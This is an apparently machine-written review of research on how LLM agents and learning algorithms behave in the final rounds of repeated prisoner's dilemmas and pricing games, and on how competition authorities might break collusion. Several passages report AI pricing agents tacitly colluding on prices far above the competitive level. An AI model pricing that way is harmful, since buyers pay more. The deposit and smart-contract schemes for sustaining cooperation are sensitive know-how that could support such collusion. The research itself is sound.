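Cooperation by the Claude models fell by about 30 percentage points between rounds 1 and 2, long before the end of the game could matter. Their opponents explain the drop. Every model in the table except GPT-5 Nano played only against scripts with fixed rules, such as tit-for-tat or constant defection. Of the 13 scripts for the prisoner's dilemma, three defect in round 1 and another chooses at random. If the rest cooperate in that round, a player who copies the opponent's last move would cooperate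 in about 73% of games in round 2.

Opus 4.6 nearly always copied its opponent's previous move. Over all rounds, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. It cooperated in 57% of final rounds, which is the rate this behavior would produce if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. The final-round rate is therefore consistent with no reaction to the end, and the gradual decline before it may only reflect opponents that had started to defect.

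Gemini 3 Pro's fall from 54% to zero in a single round must be a response to the round number. Retaliation can't explain it, because the scripts follow the same rules in round 10 as in round 9.

A later experiment largely removes this complication. De Melo, Feng and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026). The models played 20 rounds with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, presented as a choice between two investment projects. They evidently knew the length, since one of Gemini 3's explanations after round 1 mentions 19 remaining rounds. Some of the models played against a generous script, which rewards cooperation and often forgives defection. The researchers also varied the partner's stated reputation and the expressions on its computer-generated face, which gave nine conditions with ten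 games each.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated with the generous partner in the last round of all 90 games. In Affonso's data, the same model cooperated in 59% of final rounds, so many of its defections there were probably retaliation. GPT-5.2 defected in the last round of all 90 games, although the three models together cooperated with generous partners in 91% of all rounds. People who played the same game with the generous script had cooperated in 39% to 68% of final rounds, depending on the condition.

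Gemini 3 cooperated in 26 of 30 final rounds when its partner had a reputation for cooperation, but in only 2 of 10 when the partner's reputation was unknown and its expressions were competitive. Information about the partner can therefore change how the model acts in the last round, even when the partner has no opportunity to respond, so the universal defection in round 10 that Affonso found for Gemini 3 Pro is not a fixed trait of this family of models.

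Last-round behavior also changes between model versions. De Melo and colleagues had used the same design to test GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It cooperated in at least 37 of 39 final rounds in every condition with a generous partner whose reputation was good or unknown. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is not exact, because only the newer models had to explain every choice. But Affonso found a similar drop in cooperation over all rounds, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's small models, however, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

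### Why a model might cooperate to the end

Affonso favors the explanation that training has made the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake. Their written reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit even in round 10. Over all games, Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. However, a model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its choice, and Affonso acknowledges that the Claude models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation.

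Smaller models can keep cooperating to the end because they make no use of knowing which round is the last. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in June 2026. Four players each received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decided how many to put in a shared pot. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so it cost the contributor 0.6 tokens but benefited the group. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end of the game was uncertain than when it was known, but its contribution did not fall in the last round, even when the prompt pointed out that the round was the last.

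Teo concludes that the model had learned an association between indefinite games and cooperation but did not use its position within the game. This explanation is less convincing for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which passed de Melo and colleagues' quizzes about the rules and always cooperated in a control game where cooperation was also the selfish choice. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, clearly reacted to round 10. None of this proves that Sonnet 4.6 values cooperation for its own sake. A better test would have it play a single round with a stranger, so that it has no pattern of cooperation to continue, and vary how much it could gain by defecting.

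Affonso suggests that Gemini 3 Pro's behavior fits the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player imitates a cooperative one until shortly before the end. Gemini's vocabulary is consistent with this, shifting from "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect" in round 10. But a simpler calculation gives the same behavior. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, waiting one more round to defect is better if the probability that the partner keeps cooperating is above one half, the same threshold as in the experiment of Aoyagi and colleagues. Gemini's timing is therefore a good reply to a partner that will probably cooperate to the end, as scripts such as tit-for-tat do. If it had expected its partner to reason as it did, it would have defected in round 9 as well. It took only one step of the induction, so Affonso overstates the case in saying that these models have largely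 internalised the logic of finite repetition.

GPT-5 Nano's behavior looks like the result of complete backward induction, but a player who considers only the current round would also defect every time. *SODE*, an evaluation published by Jung, Oh and colleagues in May 2026, includes a single-round calculation by another model, Qwen3-8B. In round 3 of a 30-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the model calculated that if its partner cooperated with probability p, cooperation would earn 3p and defection 4p + 1. It defected because 4p + 1 is always larger. The calculation leaves out both the last round and the effect of defection on the partner's later moves. Affonso likewise describes GPT-5 Nano as deciding each round independently. If GPT-5 Nano also defected throughout a game with no known end, backward induction could not be the reason.

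### When the prompt hides the end

Fixing the number of rounds in the experimenter's code doesn't give a model a fixed horizon unless the model knows that number. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, correct a mistake of this kind in their earlier release. Their models played the prisoner's dilemma for 15 rounds and exchanged messages. Cooperation averaged between 89% and 95% in every part of the game, including the last rounds. The earlier release compared this with the prediction of constant defection, so the cooperation looked like a striking failure of backward induction.

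In fact, the prompt had shown the number of the current round but not how many would follow. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger can support cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 1/2. A model that thought the game more likely than not to continue had a good selfish reason to cooperate in round 15, so Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the comparison. They also found that a limit on the length of answers had caused some models to return nothing, and that their software had silently replaced the empty answers with fixed moves, which can look like a consistent strategy.

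Other researchers deliberately hide when the game ends. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) runs each game for 30 rounds but tells the models only that the game has a good chance of continuing. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) stops its games after ten periods and tells the agents that the number of periods is unknown. Both designs are reasonable for studying how models respond to each other, but cooperation in the final round is not evidence against backward induction, because the models cannot tell which round is the last.

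### A record of earlier episodes

Jung and colleagues come closest to testing whether the first defection moves earlier with experience. In every episode, each pair in a group of five copies of the same model played ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt stated the exact number of rounds. From the second episode on, the prompt also included the moves from the agent's earlier games, without identifying the partners, so the agents could learn from experience even though their weights stayed the same.

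The tests covered five small, openly available models. Three of them, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow requests but not to reason at length.

Some models switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting, and others defected early for no obvious reason. The models did not reproduce the human pattern of switching permanently to defection a little earlier each time the game is played. As with human beginners, the average round of first defection reflects both confusion and deliberate timing. The results therefore show neither clear unravelling nor stable cooperation until a late round.

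Jung and colleagues then turned two of the five agents into resilient cooperators, modelled on those Mao and colleagues had found among people. They prompted these two agents to keep cooperating, to respond to defection only briefly, and to avoid defecting just because the game was about to end. With these payoffs, waiting until round 10 to defect becomes more profitable than constant defection once about 5% of agents are committed cooperators, so two in five should have been more than enough.

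| Model | Change in other agents' cooperation, in percentage points | Change in the round of their first defection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 | +1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | +11.8 | +0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.9 | +0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −11.5 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −8.9 | −2.86 |

On average, agents without the special prompt first defected about 0.6 rounds later if they were reasoning models and 1.4 rounds earlier if they were instruction-tuned models. But most of the delay comes from Qwen, and all of the shift toward earlier defection comes from Gemma. A later first defection also need not mean that an agent has a different plan for the end of the game, because an agent that retaliates will defect later when more of its partners cooperate.

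The prompted cooperators were not very resilient. In mixed groups, they first defected 1.0 to 6.5 rounds earlier than in all-cooperator groups. The difference was largest for Gemma, which implies that its cooperators first defected before round 5 on average. Some of these early defections were probably the brief retaliation that the prompt allowed. Still, the experiment measures the effect of an instruction that the models followed imperfectly, not of a strategy they chose.

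Adding a one-sentence reminder that maximising the immediate payoff may not lead to the highest total score had a clearer effect on Qwen, which cooperated more and defected later. Llama changed little. This is further evidence that Qwen's early defections did not come from backward induction, which already optimises for total score and would give the same answer after the reminder.

### Patient and myopic sellers

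In pricing experiments, researchers have mostly varied how much the agents care about the future, not when the market closes. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used DeepSeek-R1 models as sellers that observed their own sales and profits but not the formula for demand. Each seller's prompt specified the period over which to maximise profit. Two patient sellers settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level, while two myopic sellers charged roughly the competitive price. Pairing a patient seller with a myopic one led to prices about 10% above the competitive level.

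Collusion also depended on the number and type of sellers. Three patient language models raised prices by 36%, four by 11%, and five by 3%. A patient language model paired with a Q-learning agent raised prices by 8% if the Q-learner kept learning and by 2% if it did not. These results make it less likely that agents from different developers would collude long enough for a breakdown near the end to matter.

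Myopic pairs of DeepSeek-R1 sellers set competitive prices, which suggests that the sellers would also undercut in a last round if they recognised that no later profit counts. Keppo and colleagues instruct the myopic sellers directly to disregard later profit, but a seller with a closing date has to infer this from the date, so a closing date also tests whether the seller makes that inference. Myopic pairs also never establish a high price, so their behavior doesn't show whether a model would break off collusion that had already lasted for many rounds.

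Milder impatience seems to matter less. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in the market model of Calvano and colleagues. Prices stayed above the competitive level even when the prompt told the agents to discount future profits. This is consistent with theory, since grim trigger can sustain collusion in that market with a discount factor as low as about 0.4.

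Fish and colleagues also have some evidence that concern about punishment raises prices. They rewound finished simulations, replaced an agent's notes to itself with text about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. It chose a higher price than it had the first time. Such concern should stop raising prices in a period the agent knows is the last, but the prompt Garra describes sets long-run profit as the goal and gives no end date.

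The strength of the effect depends on the model and the wording. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in September 2026. Runs ended above the competitive price 76% of the time when the prompt warned against undermining profitability, compared with 29% when it pointed out that a lower price can increase sales. About 5% of runs with the first prompt and none with the second exceeded the monopoly price, a lower rate than with GPT-4 agents.

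In the example runs that *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) published in September, three Claude Sonnet 4.5 sellers approached the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there until round 300. GPT-5 sellers had a price war in the middle of the session, but their prices recovered and finished above the competitive level. The lack of a late price drop is evidence about backward induction only if the agents knew that round 300 was the last.

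The prisoner's dilemma results don't show how these models would price before a stated closing date. GPT-5.2's consistent last-round defection suggests that it might keep prices high until the final round and then undercut. Claude models might not undercut, but if they cooperate out of fairness, they could also object to high prices because buyers pay for them. Sonnet 4.5's near-monopoly prices suggest that such objections had little influence on its pricing. A direct test would give identical sellers the same market and the same profit objective, and announce the closing date to only half of the pairs. Any difference between the two groups in the final rounds would then come from the announcement rather than from an instruction to be patient or myopic.

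## Changing how the game ends

Researchers who want cooperation to last can remove the known last round, or keep it and give the players something to lose by defecting in it. Competition authorities, who want collusion to fail, can ask which features of an ending make it collapse.

### Random termination

Ending the game at random removes the fixed, known horizon. With payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1, grim trigger then sustains cooperation if the probability δ of another round is at least 1/2, meaning that at least one more round follows on average. Players would still defect in a round they knew to be the last.

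Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games with random and known endings but the same expected length. In some games, students rolled a four-sided die after each round and had a 3/4 chance of playing another. In others, they knew there would be exactly four rounds. They changed partners after every game. The table shows the percentage who cooperated from the fourth game on.

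| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, four rounds expected | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
| Known, four rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |

Cooperation was about as rare in the known last round as in single-round games. Averaged over all rounds, the gap in cooperation between the two endings grew from 9 percentage points in the first game to 25 in the tenth, though only the largest groups reached a tenth game.

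Dal Bó also tested the equilibrium condition by comparing two sets of payoffs at a continuation probability of 1/2. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if that probability is at least 0.54 under the first set and 0.45 under the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second.

Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, found weaker effects. Ten pairs played under each of four rules for ending the game, all for at least 22 rounds. In the first 22 rounds, players cooperated 42% of the time if they knew that round 22 was the last and 51% if they knew only that there would be at least 22. The rate was 60% if the game had a 1/6 chance of continuing after each round from round 22 on, and 61% if the chance was 5/6. None of these differences was statistically significant, but only the players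 who knew which round was the last cooperated significantly less in rounds 20 to 22.

Equilibrium theory does not easily explain the result for the 1/6 chance, since cooperation with these payoffs requires a continuation probability of about 0.31. However, each pair played the repeated game only once. Normann and Wallace (2011), in *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma*, suggest that people may need to play the whole game several times before backward induction affects their behavior. The widening gap in Dal Bó's experiment supports this.

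A random ending doesn't prevent defection in the last round if players know it is the last when they choose. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2011) reports an experiment in which the game had a 60% chance of continuing after each round. Players submitted one choice in case the game continued and another in case the current round was the last. They cooperated 48% of the time in the first case and 15% in the second.

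One player in each pair moved second and submitted separate responses to cooperation and defection. A third of the second movers' strategies reciprocated cooperation only if the game was going to continue, and 6% also reciprocated in the last round. Fear of betrayal can't explain this difference, because these players were responding to a partner who had already cooperated. Sellers in a market with an unpredictable closing date could therefore still undercut each other at the last minute if they receive notice that it is about to close.

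But sellers may be able to collude even if they know something about the end date. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, studies players who each privately know a deadline by which the game must end. Cooperation can survive even when these deadlines are so closely correlated that the ending is almost common knowledge.

Language models don't consistently follow the equilibrium condition. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), an OpenAI model kept cooperating when the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round. Its stated reason was that cooperation could build trust if the game continued. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), most models earned the most per round in a repeated trust game when its expected length was about 13 rounds, and cooperation was also near its highest at that length. The effect of raising the expected length to 20 rounds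 varied by model.

*AI4GCC -- Track 3* (2023) suggests drawing the length of each training episode at random for agents that learn by trial and error. But a simulation must stop eventually, and an agent that counts rounds could learn to recognise the longest possible episode.

Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, tested a method that could help with this. People played in blocks of four rounds and learned only after each block whether the game had already ended during it. Any rounds after the ending didn't count. In the first round, 61% cooperated, compared with 75% under ordinary random termination. In early games, cooperation recovered at the start of each new block, but this pattern had disappeared by the twelfth game.

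### Refundable deposits

Fréchette and Yuksel also tried replacing the uncertain future with a final game that had a good equilibrium and a bad one. In theory, players could have sustained cooperation in the four earlier rounds by threatening to play the bad equilibrium at the end. But cooperation declined over those rounds, and experienced players then mostly chose the good equilibrium regardless of earlier play. Among players who cooperated in round 1, having a partner who also cooperated raised the chance of cooperation in round 5 by only 3 percentage points, compared with 62 points in the games with random endings.

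Deposits can discourage defection even if players are unwilling to punish each other at the end. In the scheme of Salizzoni and colleagues, each player may pay a set sum to a neutral intermediary after every round. Players who keep to the agreed plan get their deposits back when the game ends. The first player to depart from the plan, by defecting or skipping a payment, loses their deposits, and both players then defect until the end.

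In the ten-round example, defecting in round 10 gains 2 points, so each player must stand to lose at least 2 points by defecting. Suppose both deposit 2 points after round 9. In round 10, a player who cooperates gets 5 points plus the 2-point refund, and a player who defects gets 7 points and no refund. Both choices yield 7 points, and any larger deposit makes cooperation better.

Each player also does better by paying. A player who pays 2 points receives 7 in round 10, for a net gain of 5. One who refuses gets only 3, because the partner defects. Before round 10, the threat of losing later cooperation offsets the gain from defecting.

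Salizzoni and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient stake in the prisoner's dilemma is T − R, whatever the horizon. A cooperative player loses only from the delay in getting the stake back. If a point in the next round is worth 0.95 points now, a player whose 2-point stake is held for one round loses 0.1 points.

Their general theorem has several conditions:

- The players and the intermediary can observe every action and payment.
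- The intermediary commits to the refund rule before play begins and remains solvent.
- The threat of returning to a stage-game equilibrium could sustain the plan, with some margin, if the game never ended. For permanent cooperation in the example, this means δ > 1/2.
- The horizon is long enough for the players to build up the necessary stake.

The horizon is still fixed and known, but if these conditions hold, deposits prevent defection even in the last round. The evidence so far is only theoretical, and Salizzoni and colleagues leave experiments for future work.

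A Q-learner could learn the value of the refund because it arrives within the episode. But with a stake of exactly 2 points, small errors in its estimates could lead it to defect, so a larger stake would be safer. Training could also fail earlier, because agents that still choose at random would often forfeit their deposits and might learn to stop making them before they learned to cooperate.

Sellers would need to risk only a little money. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, undercutting the monopoly price gains about 75 units of profit. Over 20 rounds, each seller could build up a stake of that size with 19 payments of about 4 units, just over 1% of its monopoly profit per round. But an intermediary that returns money only to sellers who keep prices high is strong evidence of an explicit agreement. Salizzoni and colleagues mention that a smart contract, a program that releases funds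 automatically, could serve as the intermediary for artificial agents.

### Commitment by one player

A player who publicly commits to grim trigger before play can keep a partner cooperating through round 9, but the partner still defects in round 10. No promise about the committed player's own moves can prevent this, because both players move at the same time and defecting gains the partner 2 points whether the committed player cooperates or defects.

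The committed player can, however, get more than an equal share. Suppose she commits to cooperate with probability 0.55 in each round until her partner defects, and to defect in every round after that. His best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns him 34 points on average, compared with about 32 if he defects from the start. She earns about 55, more than the 50 from full mutual cooperation. One-sided commitment therefore delays the partner's defection until the last round without changing the fixed horizon, but it can also let the committed player exploit her partner.

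To prevent defection in round 10, each player's commitment must depend on the other's. Adam Kalai and colleagues studied such commitments in 2010. For example, each player could submit a program that cooperates in all ten rounds if the other player's program is identical, and otherwise always defects. A player who submitted a different program would earn at most 30 points instead of 50. This works only if each program can inspect the other and neither player can replace their program after play begins. Salizzoni and colleagues therefore classify such commitments as a form of outside enforcement.

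### Very short reaction times

Another change keeps the closing time known but lets players react to each other more quickly. Friedman and Oprea had people play for 60 seconds with a visible clock, switching between cooperation and defection whenever they liked while payoffs accumulated continuously. Comparison games divided the same 60 seconds into eight rounds. Mutual cooperation pays 10 and the sucker payoff is 0, while T and P denote the temptation and punishment payoffs.

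| T | P | Median mutual cooperation, continuous play | Median mutual cooperation, eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% |

Fast reactions make early defection unprofitable. The median player responded to a defection in about 0.6 seconds, so a defector exploited the partner only briefly and could then lose the benefits of cooperation for the rest of the minute. Quick responses also reduce how much a player loses by offering cooperation or by waiting too long to defect. In the running example, a player who never defects first loses at most 4 points, however many rounds there are. That is 8% of the payoff from full cooperation with ten rounds, but about 1% with 60.

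Friedman and Oprea derive a formula for the median share of time that players spend cooperating. It assumes that players tolerate small losses and that the times at which they plan to defect are spread evenly over the last part of the game:

1 − √2 × Tτ/(10 − P)

Here τ is the reaction time as a share of the whole game. On this scale, the payoffs of the running example become T = 15 and P = 5. The formula predicts 58% cooperation with 10 rounds and 93% with 60. In further experiments with 2 to 60 rounds, cooperation rose from almost nothing to nearly the level of continuous play, close to the formula's predictions.

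Cooperation still declined near the end, falling below 75% with five seconds left and below 50% with one second left. Short reaction times thus confine late defection to a small part of the game without removing the fixed horizon. The effect may be weaker with more sellers. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) found less cooperation in larger groups, although their continuous-time games had no fixed end.

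When pricing programs change prices more often, each round is shorter, so the gain from late undercutting is smaller relative to the episode's total profit. But a Q-learner that observes the round number evaluates the last round separately, and undercutting is still just as profitable relative to that round's payoff. It may therefore still learn to defect at the very end.

### Training beyond the cut-off

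An episode can end because the market closes or because the researcher stops the simulation. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that learning agents should treat these cases differently. If the task has a time limit, the agent should observe how much time is left. If the limit exists only for training, the last update should still include the estimated value of what would have come next.

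Suppose a Q-learner doesn't observe the round number, faces a grim-trigger partner and gives the next round a weight of 0.9. If the program treats round 10 as a real ending, that round's updates give 5 points for cooperating and 7 for defecting. Had the game continued, the agent would have earned further rewards worth 50 after cooperating or 30 after defecting. With those rewards included, cooperating is worth 5 + 0.9 × 50 = 50, and defecting is worth 7 + 0.9 × 30 = 34.

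This correction removes the fixed horizon from the learning problem. It fails if the agent observes the round number, because the agent then needs values for round 11, which it never plays. If those values all stay at zero, the agent learns to defect in round 10 as before.

Gymnasium, a widely used toolkit for building training environments, has separate signals for a task that has ended and an episode that was cut short. Researchers who simulate a closing date should use the first signal. If they use the second, agents could keep prices high until the last round because they trained as if the market never closes. In a market with a real closing date, a rival could profit by undercutting such an agent in the last round.

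### Agents that shape their partners' learning

When opponent-shaping agents update their policies, they take into account what their partner will learn from their defections, which ordinary Q-learners don't do. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2018, and pairs of their agents learned to play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents couldn't see the round number, so the result doesn't show how they would behave in a known last round.

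The ten-round example suggests how shaping could help there. Suppose two agents cooperate throughout and one starts defecting in round 10 of every episode. It gains 2 points per episode until its partner learns to defect there too, which takes about seven episodes with a learning rate of 0.1. From then on, both earn 3 points in round 10 instead of 5. After about 14 episodes, the agent has lost everything it gained, and in each later episode it earns 2 points less than if both had kept cooperating. An agent that foresees this will cooperate in round 10 unless training is about to end.

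The partner must also anticipate the effects of its own defections. If it is an ordinary Q-learner that observes the round number, a shaping agent can't give it a reason to cooperate in round 10, because any reward would come in a later episode.

Shaping therefore keeps the fixed horizon of each episode and relies on future episodes to deter late defection. If both agents know which training episode is the last, backward induction can start again from that episode. Cooperation may also become vulnerable once a designer stops training one agent, because a rival that is still learning can then defect without teaching the frozen agent to retaliate.

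### Making collusion collapse

A competition authority could try to separate agents that have learned to collude. In 2022, Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn found that collusive pricing policies broke down when agents met rivals outside the setting in which they had trained. Collusion survived better when designers restricted the strategies the agents could learn, because the agents then adapted less closely to a particular rival. In the 2026 tests by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, changing partners also eliminated most of the collusion.

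Those tests changed opponents after training, in markets without a closing date. If opponents changed between episodes during training, each episode would still have a fixed, known horizon. An agent could no longer punish a last-round defection in the next episode, which should make late defection more attractive, but it could still punish earlier defections within the same episode. People often learn strategies that work with strangers. In the month-long experiment of Mao and colleagues, players typically cooperated for at least the first six rounds with each new partner. Programs trained against many different rivals might similarly learn to keep colluding when their opponent changes.

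An authority can't easily reassign airlines to new competitors, but it could limit how much firms coordinate the design and training of their pricing programs. Such a rule would target the similarity that makes it easier for independently trained agents to collude.

Announcing a closing date seems less promising. In Normann and Wallace's experiment, a known end significantly reduced cooperation only in the last three of 22 rounds. Reducing the number of rounds had a larger effect in the laboratory. Cooperation never became established when Friedman and Oprea divided their one-minute game into two or four rounds, and in Dal Bó's two-round games the cooperation rate was only 13% in the first round and 7% in the second.

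These results suggest limiting how often sellers can change prices before a closing date. Friedman and Oprea cite a case in which faster price changes may have harmed buyers. In the early 1990s, a computerized system let US airlines adjust fares and monitor rivals quickly. According to the US Department of Justice, the resulting cooperation between airlines cost consumers up to $2 billion.

Limiting how often sellers can change prices would keep the horizon known but leave fewer chances to punish undercutting. Sellers would also find it harder to respond to changes in demand. And if prices are high because the programs have learned poorly, the programs could take longer to learn that undercutting is profitable.
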